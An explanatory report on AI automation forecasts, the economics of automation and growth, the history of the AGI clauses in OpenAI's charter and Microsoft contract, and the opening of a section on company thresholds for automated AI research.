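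The forecasters changed their minds after METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. They published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, but think these are very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

The difference from the 2016 survey, in which AI researchers put the automation of their own job between 2096 and 2140, is seventy years or more. Part of it comes from the definitions. AI could win the AI Futures Project's comparison by being much faster at most of the work, even if people were still better at some of it. Full automation of the occupation is a similar but slightly stricter test, because machines would have to do the job better without any human help. But most of the difference comes from ten years of progress and from who is making the forecast.

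| Forecast | Year made | Target | Unit | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Most professions, at the level of a typical person | Jobs | 2040–2050 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | Every task | Tasks | 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | Every occupation | Jobs | 2136 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | 90 percent of paid tasks | Tasks | 2043 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | 99 percent of paid tasks | Tasks | 2068 |
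| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Every task | Tasks | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Every occupation | Jobs | 2116 |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2026 | Most text-based tasks, with 88 to 97 percent success | Tasks | 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues | 2026 | AI research at a company | One occupation | 2027 |

The dates in the first seven rows are for a 50% chance. In the table, counting jobs does not consistently give later dates than counting tasks. The threshold and the year of the forecast matter at least as much as whether the forecast counts jobs or tasks.

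### Real disagreement

Forecasts show how much experts disagree only if the experts answered the same question at the same time, and such answers differ widely. Among the respondents in 2023 who gave the number of years until HLMI was as likely as not, 15 percent said 7 years or fewer and 15 percent said 50 or more, according to Adamczewski. For FAOL the corresponding figures were 20 and 200 years. The spread among answers about tasks was therefore nearly as large as the gap between the typical answers about tasks and about jobs.

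Some of these differences correspond to respondents' backgrounds. In 2016, respondents with a first degree from an Asian university expected HLMI 44 years earlier than North Americans did, but by 2023 Asian respondents expected it only 11 years earlier than everyone else. In 2018, attendees of a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than attendees of two general AI conferences. None of these groups had better information about the definition, so they disagreed about the pace of progress.

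*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Anthropic, found that over half of the company's staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of US workers. The staff also expect faster progress in general, and 91 percent of them expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults.

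When asked about their own work, an Anthropic engineer and a nurse have different work in mind. Anthropic's staff probably do more of the things AI is already good at. Of those who use AI at work, 59 percent of staff and 26 percent of US adults said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less. Staff also know the newest models better than most people do and have a financial interest in the models' success.

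Among both the public and the people building AI, those who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and Sacher and colleagues found the link to be about equally strong in the two groups. This suggests that the groups disagree much more about how soon AI will be able to do the work than about what that would mean for jobs.

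## What share of tasks must be automated before economic growth changes?

No single share of automated tasks marks the point at which growth speeds up. The economists Jones and Tonetti estimate in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) that machines did 33 percent of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, yet growth was stable over that time. Forecasting a milestone defined by its effects, such as Nadella's 10 percent growth or Karnofsky's comparison with the industrial revolution, therefore requires knowing how many tasks are automated, what those tasks are worth, and how much the economy depends on the remaining ones.

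### When AI affects a small part of the economy

The simplest link between tasks and output is a rule that Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, used for a forecast he first released in 2024:

gain in productivity = affected tasks' share of GDP × average cost saving on them

If AI cuts the cost of work worth 10 percent of GDP by a fifth, the economy can produce about 2 percent more with the same workers and machines. Acemoglu expected AI to affect roughly 5 percent of the economy within ten years and to cut costs there by roughly 15 percent. That gives a gain of less than 1 percent over the decade, or under 0.1 percentage points a year.

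Both of Acemoglu's inputs now look low. His cost savings come from early experiments in which people used AI as an assistant, before AI agents could finish whole projects. The earlier estimate of $360 for a successful Remote Labor Index project, against an average fee of $600, implies a saving of 40 percent before the cost of checking. If AI affected 20 percent of the economy, which is only an assumption, that saving would raise productivity by 8 percent over ten years, or about 0.8 points a year. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's choices, calculated a similar 0.7 points a year in 2024.

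The rule is accurate only for small changes, because it treats the affected tasks' share of GDP as fixed. When AI makes a large part of the economy's work much cheaper, spending shifts towards the tasks that are still expensive. The effect on growth then depends on how well the cheap tasks can substitute for the expensive ones.

### When AI does most tasks for free

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. In a common production function, output Y depends on the amount yᵢ of each task:

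Y = [ average of yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 0.5, this simplifies to one divided by the average of 1/yᵢ. Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks and 100 workers, one on each task, and that each worker produces one unit. Output is then 1. If AI does 90 of the tasks for free and in unlimited amounts, 1/yᵢ is zero for each of them. What happens next depends on the workers:

- If everyone stays in their old task, the other ten tasks still have one unit each. The average of 1/yᵢ is 0.1, so output rises tenfold.
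- If everyone moves to the ten remaining tasks, each of these has ten units. The average of 1/yᵢ is 0.01, so output rises a hundredfold.

Growth then stops, even if more AI is added, until AI learns another task, the population grows, or people become more productive. The hundredfold gain also assumes that a former bookkeeper is as good at nursing or roofing as anyone else, so the real result would probably fall between the two.

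The table shows the same calculation for other elasticities. Each figure is the maximum possible output, as a multiple of its original level.

| Elasticity | 50% of tasks free, workers stay | 50% free, workers move | 90% free, workers stay | 90% free, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 16 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit |

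With an elasticity of 1, no task puts a ceiling on output. Suppose workers stay in their current tasks and AI multiplies the output of the 90 automated tasks by 10, then 100, then 1,000. With an elasticity of 0.5, total output rises to 5.3, 9.2 and 9.9 times its original level, approaching a ceiling of 10. With an elasticity of 1, it reaches 7.9, 63 and 501 times that level and keeps rising.

Even a very large improvement can therefore have a small effect on GDP. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if AI did all the work of the software industry, about 2 percent of US GDP, for free and without limit, GDP would rise by about 2 percent at an elasticity of 0.5. If it did the same for cognitive work worth a third of GDP, the gain would be 50 percent at an elasticity of 0.5 and less than 20 percent at 0.3, their preferred value.

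The right elasticity is uncertain. One study that Jones and Tonetti cite estimates it at 0.4 to 0.5, and another source, used in a model discussed below, at 0.45 to 0.87. These estimates describe how firms substituted between capital and labour when people still did much of the work, so they are weak evidence of how well an economy could cope with a shortage of the last 10 percent of tasks.

### How fast the human share shrinks

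Growth depends more on the speed of automation than on the share of tasks already automated. With an elasticity of 0.5 and workers who move freely, halving the share of tasks that people do quadruples output, whether that share falls from 50 to 25 percent or from 2 to 1 percent. Output grows by 3.5 percent a year if the halving takes 40 years, and by 32 percent a year if it takes five.

This helps explain how the automated share could rise from 33 to 81 percent without faster growth. In Jones and Tonetti's estimates, the share of tasks left to people fell steadily from 67 to 19 percent over 73 years, about 1.7 percent a year, while economic growth also stayed steady.

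The gains also lag behind the number of tasks automated. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm gives a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch saves nothing at first. The firm gains afterwards because the machine keeps improving at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. They estimate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the private business sector would have lost 87 percent of its later productivity growth.

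Their history of automation is rough. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks firms had automated in each year, a method they call "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half of what the tool reported, the estimated advantage of machines could be as small as 0.1 points a year instead of 3.6. Their list of tasks is also fixed. It contains work people have always done, such as tilling the soil, so a tractor counts as a new way of doing an old task. The 81 percent therefore can't be compared with the shares of O*NET tasks in earlier sections, because O*NET's tasks describe present jobs.

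Jones and Tonetti call tasks with an elasticity of substitution below 1 "weak links", because the scarcest one holds back all the others, as in the O-ring model of a single job. In their simulations, if AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040.

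In the faster future, income becomes infinite before 2060 if AI can eventually do every task. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth falls back towards the 0.5 percent a year at which people improve. In the slower future, the two assumptions give almost the same path for the next 75 years, so whether AI can do the last few percent of tasks matters little until automation gets close to them.

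Critics think growth rises too slowly in these simulations. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the disagreement largely to the economists' view that weak links are a serious constraint. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about a talk by Jones, growth reached 13 percent by 2040 in the paper's fastest scenario. The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then, because they think automation will come earlier than Jones assumes. Even 13 percent growth would exceed Nadella's threshold.

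Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links may delay AI's benefits but bring its risks sooner. Society needs nearly all its links to work, so an attacker who uses AI to break one, for example by hacking the financial system, could do great damage long before AI has automated the others. A growth-based milestone could therefore come too late to serve as a warning.

### Models that produce dates

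Forecasting when growth will speed up also requires an estimate of when AI will be able to do each share of tasks. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model bases this estimate on computing power. In the model, takeoff begins when AI can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks and ends when it can do 100 percent, with tasks weighted by their value in a base-year economy. The list of tasks excludes physical work and is fixed, so new kinds of work do not push back the end point.

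The length of the takeoff depends on what Davidson calls the FLOP gap, the difference between the computation needed to train AI that can do 20 percent of the tasks and AI that can do all of them. If AI that can do all of them takes 10,000 times as much computation to train, and training computation grows tenfold every two years, the takeoff lasts eight years. Higher investment during the takeoff would shorten it.

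*GATE* (2025), a paper by Epoch AI, builds a similar idea into a model of the whole economy. By default, AI can do 10 percent of all labour tasks at the start, and every task once training reaches about 10^36.5 operations. The automated share stays at 10 percent until training computation reaches about a millionth of that amount, then rises by about 15 percentage points with each tenfold increase. A planner who wants to maximise people's long-run consumption decides how much to invest in AI, and has more to invest as AI increases output.

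Epoch chose the starting share of 10 percent partly so that the model's spending on computing would match actual spending, so the figure is not a count of tasks. Epoch allows starting shares from 5 to 20 percent and elasticities from 0.17 to 0.83, with a default elasticity of 0.61. The table shows how much the combined output of all labour tasks could rise if AI did unlimited amounts of the tasks automated at the start and workers did not switch tasks.

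| Starting share of tasks | Elasticity 0.17 | Elasticity 0.61 (default) | Elasticity 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 8% | 29% |
| 10% (default) | 2% | 18% | 69% |
| 20% | 5% | 41% | 205% |

With these ranges, the potential gain from tasks that AI can already do runs from a 1 percent increase in output to a tripling. The elasticity makes the larger difference. In the default case, total output would rise by less, about 11 percent, because labour tasks account for only 65 percent of it and the rest depends on buildings and equipment.

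The full simulations add the effect of automating more tasks over time. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that with the default settings, world growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and 30 percent a year when it can do 50 to 70 percent. They then made the model more cautious by assuming that investors were unsure how far automation could go, AI developers captured only part of the benefit of their research, and workers could not change tasks. Growth was still 12 percent when AI could do 40 percent of tasks. Growth also usually accelerated under stricter weak links, probably because *GATE* assumes that enough computation will eventually automate everything.

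The model's levels of growth and investment are not credible as forecasts, and Potlogea and Ho do not defend them. The default model projects 23 percent growth in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely, and its ideal investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that introduced the model, advises against treating the results as precise predictions. The model assumes that AI can do physical tasks without robots, which makes growth too fast, but it leaves out all progress in other technologies, which makes growth too slow.

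In *GATE*, economic growth exceeds 20 percent when 30 percent of tasks are automated, while in Jones and Tonetti it is about 2 percent when 81 percent are automated. These results are compatible because the shares refer to different lists of tasks and the models assume very different speeds of automation. In *GATE*, the planner spends a fifth of world output on AI almost immediately, so the human share shrinks within years instead of decades.

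### Growth while people still have jobs

Labour can also stop limiting growth before AI can do every task. In the simplest version of Korinek and Suh's model, a machine and a worker are equally good at any task that both can do. People are scarce as long as the tasks that only they can do need more workers than there are. If the economy has enough machines to do the work of nine people for every worker, people stop being scarce when the automated share reaches 90 percent. Beyond that point some people compete with machines, wages fall to what a machine would earn for the same work, and adding machines increases output roughly in proportion. But if the economy builds enough machines to do the work of 99 people for every worker, the threshold rises to 99 percent and people become scarce again.

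That model treats every task as essential. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, drops this assumption and divides work into two kinds:

- Bottleneck work: the economy cannot keep growing unless the amount of this work grows too, or its value rises without limit. Restrepo's possible examples include producing food and energy, logistics, science and national security.
- Supplementary work: the economy can keep growing while the amount of this work stays the same and its value stays limited. His possible examples include crafts, hospitality, design, customer support and the work of judges.

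Restrepo assumes that AI could do all work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. He shows that the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, though it may leave some supplementary work to people because computing power is more useful elsewhere. From then on, output grows as fast as computing power. If AI also does scientific research, output grows faster, but it does not explode unless computing power does.

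People can still work in this economy, including on bottleneck work alongside AI. A worker earns the value of the computing power she saves, and that value stops rising in the long run. If all work is bottleneck work and the economy's computers can do as much as all its workers, labour receives half of all income. If the computers can do a hundred times as much, labour receives about 1 percent, although wages are the same in both cases.

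That point may be far off. On Restrepo's figures, the world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations a second, and a human brain performs the equivalent of 10^16 to 10^18. If AI needed as much computation as a brain to do a person's work, replacing 3.6 billion workers would take at least 36,000 times today's computing power. AI may need much less for many tasks, but the calculation shows why AI could be able to do a job years before there is enough computing power for it to do everyone's job.

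Restrepo and Jones disagree mainly about whether the work that people keep is essential to growth. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that may stay human for decades include calming a confused patient with dementia, running a kindergarten and playing professional sport. An economy could probably keep growing with a fixed amount of professional sport. This is less clear for care, since richer people might pay ever more for a nurse's time. Restrepo accepts that which work is essential depends on what people will want in the future, so a list of today's tasks cannot settle the question.

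*Data-Driven Automation* gives another reason human work could persist for a long time. If capital is fixed, the share of tasks people do shrinks quickly at first and then ever more slowly, because people remain cheaper for some tasks that machines can do. If capital can also accumulate, the model produces explosive growth while wages stagnate.

A count of jobs can miss such a change. Suppose computers produce 90 units of output and people produce 10 units of supplementary work. If computing power grows by 30 percent a year and everyone keeps the same job, total output rises more than twelvefold in ten years and people's share of it falls below 1 percent, yet no jobs are automated. A count of jobs can also exaggerate the effect of automation on growth. If AI replaced every worker in an industry that accounts for 1 percent of GDP, many jobs could be lost, but at an elasticity of 0.5 output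 would rise only once, by about 1 percent.

Growth depends on the share of bottleneck work that still needs people, weighted by its value in a fixed base year, and especially on how fast that share is falling. Nobody can measure this directly, because it requires knowing which tasks are bottlenecks. Labour's share of income would give a clue. If some essential tasks always need people, workers crowd into them, labour's share eventually approaches 100 percent, and growth slows. If the remaining human work is only supplementary, labour's share approaches zero and growth continues. Everyone could have a job in either case, so the employment rate may not distinguish them.

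## What became of the AGI triggers in OpenAI's charter and its Microsoft contract?

From 2019 to 2026, money and obligations at OpenAI depended on the definition of AGI. OpenAI's charter includes a pledge to stop competing if a suitable rival gets close to AGI first, and under its contract with Microsoft, Microsoft would lose some of its rights once OpenAI reached AGI. The pledge is still in the charter, although OpenAI's newer principles leave it out. The two companies dropped the contract clause in April 2026, and four months later OpenAI's president said he thought the company had reached AGI.

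### The pledge to stop competing

OpenAI wrote in its charter that late-stage AGI development could become a race that left too little time for safety. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but its example of a typical trigger was a "better-than-even chance" that the rival would succeed within two years.

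The pledge takes effect on a forecast because it is meant to prevent a race and would be useless once somebody had won. The forecast depends on what counts as AGI, so two people who agree about a rival's abilities and rate of progress could still disagree about whether the pledge applies. The table takes four of the survey forecasts described earlier and subtracts two years from each date.

| What counts as AGI | Forecast | Even chance by | Pledge takes effect |
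|---|---|---|---|
| Half of paid tasks | Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 2028 | 2026 |
| Most professions | Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 2040–2050 | 2038–2048 |
| Every task | Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2047 | 2045 |
| Every occupation | Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2116 | 2114 |

The bottom two rows set a stricter standard than the charter's "most". All four forecasts are for AI from any developer, so the chance that one particular rival has built it would pass 50 percent later.

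The surveys differ in more than their unit, but the unit alone can still make a large difference. In the earlier calculation with twenty independent tasks per job, AI became able to do half of all jobs about 7.6 years after it could do half of all tasks. If AI could do half of all tasks in 2028, the pledge would take effect in 2026 under a task count and around 2034 under a job count. By counting jobs, OpenAI could keep competing during the years between and truthfully say that its condition had not been met.

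The example condition could also go unmet when AGI is likely. If three rivals each had an independent 30 percent chance of building AGI within two years, there would be a 66 percent chance that at least one succeeded. But none would have a better-than-even chance on its own, so OpenAI could keep racing all three. If forecasters underestimate progress, as Todd found they mostly had, OpenAI would step aside less than two years before AGI.

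The charter names no outside judge, so OpenAI would decide how close a rival was and whether it was value-aligned and safety-conscious. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls the company, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, so the Foundation's board would presumably have the final say. OpenAI has a strong commercial reason to read the definition strictly. In 2026 it was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $1 trillion, according to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, and few investors would pay that much for a company that was about to stop competing.

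By late 2026 there was at least a case for invoking the pledge. On the Remote Labor Index, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 succeeded about twice as often as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the best Anthropic score had risen by more than 25 points since Fable 5, to 41.3 percent. If AGI is defined by the share of whole freelance projects AI can complete, Anthropic looked likely to pass 50 percent within two years. If it is defined by the share of jobs, the case is much weaker, because no test has shown AI doing a complete job. There is no public record of OpenAI invoking the pledge for Anthropic or anyone else.

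### Does the pledge still stand?

Willison (2026) found in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that the charter had not changed since at least March 2019. OpenAI's website still carried the charter's pledge in June 2026.

OpenAI no longer presents the charter as its main guide. In April 2026 Altman published five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. They contain no promise to stop competing. Altman expects only that there will be periods when OpenAI needs to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is broader than the charter's pledge because no rival has to be ahead, but much weaker because it has no triggering condition and does not commit OpenAI to give anything up. In its June public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026)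 named these principles, not the charter, as the guide to its work.

OpenAI has not withdrawn its charter, so Euronews (2026) went a little too far in concluding that the company would no longer step aside for a safer project. But Altman does not mention that pledge in his principles or explain whether it still applies, even though he promises there to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change.

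There is a reasonable argument for abandoning the pledge. Altman wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer is to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. If OpenAI put its staff and computers behind the leading project, that project would be more likely to be the only one with AGI. But Altman's argument assumes that spreading the technology widely is safer than slowing the race, which is close to the opposite of what worried OpenAI in 2018.

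In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* described two parts of the company's structure meant to keep its incentives in line with a good outcome. One was the pledge, and the other was a cap on shareholders' returns, so that investors would not push the company to take catastrophic risks for unlimited profit. The cap ended with the company's 2025 restructuring, and shareholders now hold ordinary equity and share in any increase in its value.

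### Microsoft's rights before AGI

In July 2019 Microsoft invested in OpenAI and became the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's technology. OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", so the deal excluded AGI from the start. The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in a lawsuit by Elon Musk. TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable ...".

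This is almost the charter's wording, but the contract uses "a system" instead of "systems", so it seems to require one system that can do most of the work. In the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, a similar requirement made the median date for 90 percent of paid tasks 7.5 years later.

A clause in the Microsoft contract let OpenAI's board decide whether the company had reached AGI and, if so, cut off Microsoft's access to the technology. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, the clause was meant to keep such powerful technology from ending up with a single profit-driven company.

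The clause gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early, since a declaration would free it from its largest partner. But OpenAI also had a reason to wait while it relied on Microsoft for money and computing. Microsoft wanted any declaration to come as late as possible. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in Musk's lawsuit that Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" by outsourcing much of its core development, GeekWire reported. According to The Decoder, the contract barred Microsoft from building its own AGI until 2030, so a declaration could have left it without OpenAI's newest technology or the right to build a replacement.

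### AGI defined by profit

When Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023, the companies added a profit test for AGI. According to a report by The Information that Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The maximum owed to Microsoft was $92 billion at the time. The Decoder, citing a later report, describes this test as an additional category called "Sufficient AGI". Microsoft's exclusive rights would end once OpenAI's board decided that its AI could earn the required profits.

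The test required only the ability to earn the profits, so nobody could settle the question by reading OpenAI's accounts. Like the charter's pledge, the test depended on a forecast, and the contract gave Microsoft the right to approve the forecasting method.

The $100 billion profit threshold had little to do with the share of work AI can do. A company that made a profit of $200 a year from each of 100 million subscribers would reach it in five years, even if its AI only helped them with their work and replaced nobody. The threshold is about 3 percent of one year's pay in the 44 occupations that GDPval covers. The test makes more sense as protection for Microsoft's investment than as a definition of general intelligence, since it tied the end of Microsoft's exclusive rights to the return the company was owed.

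Under the profit test, OpenAI still had an incentive to declare AGI early, but it was harder to act on. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* concluded that OpenAI was more stuck with Microsoft than Microsoft was with OpenAI. Microsoft could delay a declaration by rejecting the method, although refusing every reasonable method would probably have led to a dispute.

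By 2025 the two chief executives were disagreeing openly. Altman suggested that AGI was close, while Nadella dismissed such talk as "AGI hype" and preferred his own test of 10 percent world economic growth. Each man's view matched his company's financial interest, though both may have been sincere. Microsoft wanted to remove the clause, and it could block the restructuring that OpenAI needed before selling shares to the public. The companies discussed a compromise that would have replaced AGI with "artificial superintelligence", postponing the trigger.

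### The expert panel

Under the restructuring deal of 28 October 2025, an independent panel of experts must verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has achieved AGI. Previously OpenAI alone could decide, and Microsoft reportedly feared that it would declare AGI prematurely (Fortune, 2025).

The deal also reduced what Microsoft stood to lose once AGI was reached. Until then, Microsoft kept its exclusive rights, as well as exclusivity in offering OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure. Its access to OpenAI's research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. But its licence to models and products would run until 2032 and include models developed after AGI. The original clause was meant to keep AGI out of the hands of one profit-driven company. By extending the licence to models developed after AGI, the companies largely gave up that protection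 six months before they dropped the clause itself.

OpenAI's payments to Microsoft still depended on the panel. OpenAI paid Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue, and TMTPost's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*, a Chinese analysis from September 2026, explains that these payments would have ended once the panel verified AGI. It puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at $40 billion in mid-2026. At that level, OpenAI would have saved about $8 billion for each year sooner that the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would have lost the same amount, but it owned 27 percent of OpenAI and could have recovered roughly $2 billion if the whole saving had become profit.

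OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI as soon as it expected the panel to agree, but not before, because a rejection would have been embarrassing. The panel would have had to decide what "most economically valuable work" meant. By the earlier estimates, AI could do most of that work in late 2026 only if the panel weighted the work by wages and accepted GDPval scores, so the choice of unit and test could have been worth billions of dollars a year. When the companies announced the panel, they did not say who would sit on it or what unit it would use.

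On 27 February 2026, after Amazon agreed to a large deal with OpenAI, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their contract's definition of AGI and its process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. They dropped both on 27 April.

### The end of the clause

In the amendment of 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) agreed to keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The payments are subject to a total cap, which press reports put at $38 billion, a figure neither company has confirmed. Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

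OpenAI's announcement does not mention AGI. Willison read the phrase about technology progress as the end of the AGI clause, as did Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed in September that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger.

The table summarises the four versions.

| Version | What counted as AGI | Who decided | Effect of a declaration | OpenAI's incentive |
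|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | One system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board | Microsoft loses access to the new technology | Declare early, once it can manage without Microsoft |
| 2023 | Ability to earn investors' maximum profits, about $100 billion | OpenAI's board, using a method Microsoft approves | Microsoft's exclusive rights end | Declare early, if Microsoft accepts the method |
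| October 2025 | Not published | OpenAI, subject to an expert panel | Exclusive rights, research access and revenue payments end | Declare as soon as the panel is likely to agree |
| April 2026 | No contractual definition | Nobody | None | None from the contract |

Without the clause, OpenAI's statements about AGI no longer affected its payments. It still had other motives for making such statements, such as attracting customers and investors before a share sale.

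### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves and betraying commitments that he and other early donors had relied on. His claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, did not depend on what AGI means, although the trial in spring 2026 could have produced a court's view on that question. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers also warned the lawyers against turning the case into a broad trial about the dangers of AI, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI* (2026).

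On 18 May the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claims (Fortune, 2026). His lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had kept its early promises or whether it had come close to AGI. For the history of the definition, the trial's main result was the publication of the 2019 contract.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a press briefing, Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and that it would be reasonable to call Astra the first AGI model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). He personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to judge whether Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

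When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual role and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack account quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). He was therefore giving a personal opinion at a product launch, and OpenAI made no formal declaration.

Some coverage made Brockman's claim sound more definite. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reported that he had told journalists Astra qualified as AGI, but also quoted him leaving the decision to the reader and adding, "I think we're there."

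News reports also gave different accounts of the standard Astra was supposed to have met. The Next Web used OpenAI's description of systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Forlini wrote that OpenAI had once defined AGI as a system that could do all economically valuable work at least as well as people. The charter requires AI to outperform people at most of that work, not all of it. Under Forlini's version, Brockman's claim would have meant that Astra could also do physical jobs such as roofing and nursing.

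OpenAI did not support the claim with GDPval, its own best evidence about economic work, which TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* noted was missing from the launch materials. The omission left readers without the figure most relevant to the charter's definition, though it does not mean that Astra did badly on the test. In an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called AGI "this blurry thing" and said that OpenAI had originally expected it to arrive at a point that everyone would recognise.

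OpenAI's leaders also disagreed with one another. TMTPost reports that in late August Altman said OpenAI had not quite reached AGI but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, thought the company was 80 percent of the way there, though that figure has no clear meaning without a unit. After the launch, Altman reportedly dismissed the announcement of AGI as an irrelevant marketing term.

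The charter's pledge covers only rivals that come close to AGI before OpenAI does, so it can no longer apply if Brockman is right, but it still could if Altman's August view is right. OpenAI no longer has a procedure for deciding between the two views.

### Was it sensible to drop the clause?

The clause made two companies' finances depend on a term they had never defined precisely, and it gave each a financial incentive to interpret that term in its own favour. It also created uncertainty for investors and for customers who used OpenAI's models through Microsoft. The analysts Foley interviewed thought that the new deal, which ended the clause, would reduce customers' dependence on a single supplier and might ease regulators' concerns about it. Non-exclusive licensing also achieved part of what the 2019 clause would have allowed only after AGI.

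The counterargument is that the clause forced OpenAI to treat AGI as a factual question. The blog monkfrom.earth describes the clause as a promise to make the arrival of AGI public. From October 2025, OpenAI would have had to convince outside experts to benefit from declaring AGI. In September 2026, Brockman could make his claim without convincing anyone, and Siegler saw no downside for OpenAI in using the term for marketing.

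The clause was always a weak public check, though. The public learned of the profit test from leaked documents and of the 2019 contract's wording from a lawsuit. Only OpenAI could start the panel's review, so it could have built AGI and said nothing if secrecy had been worth more to it than the payments. The panel would have guarded only against false or premature claims.

Those are the claims the public is most likely to hear before a share sale, so dropping the panel was a real loss. The companies could have ended the link to payments and kept the panel. Its judgment would have been easier to trust with no money depending on it. They would still have needed to publish a list of work, a unit and a threshold for the panel to apply.

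According to Fried, OpenAI delayed Astra's release for extra safety testing after finding that its hacking abilities could reach the "critical" level in the company's safety policy. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, which testers can check without agreeing on what AGI is.

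## How do AI companies decide when AI research itself has been automated?

The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set capability levels for AI that helps build better AI. The companies single out AI research because AI that could do it might speed up its own improvement, and dangerous abilities could then arrive faster than anyone could prepare for them. Each policy therefore has to specify how much of the researchers' work AI must do, or how much it must speed up that work, before the company takes stronger precautions.

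### The thresholds in three policies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, gives two ways to reach its threshold for automated research and development (R&D). One is for Anthropic's models to be able to "fully substitute" for all its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities, if automation plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling.

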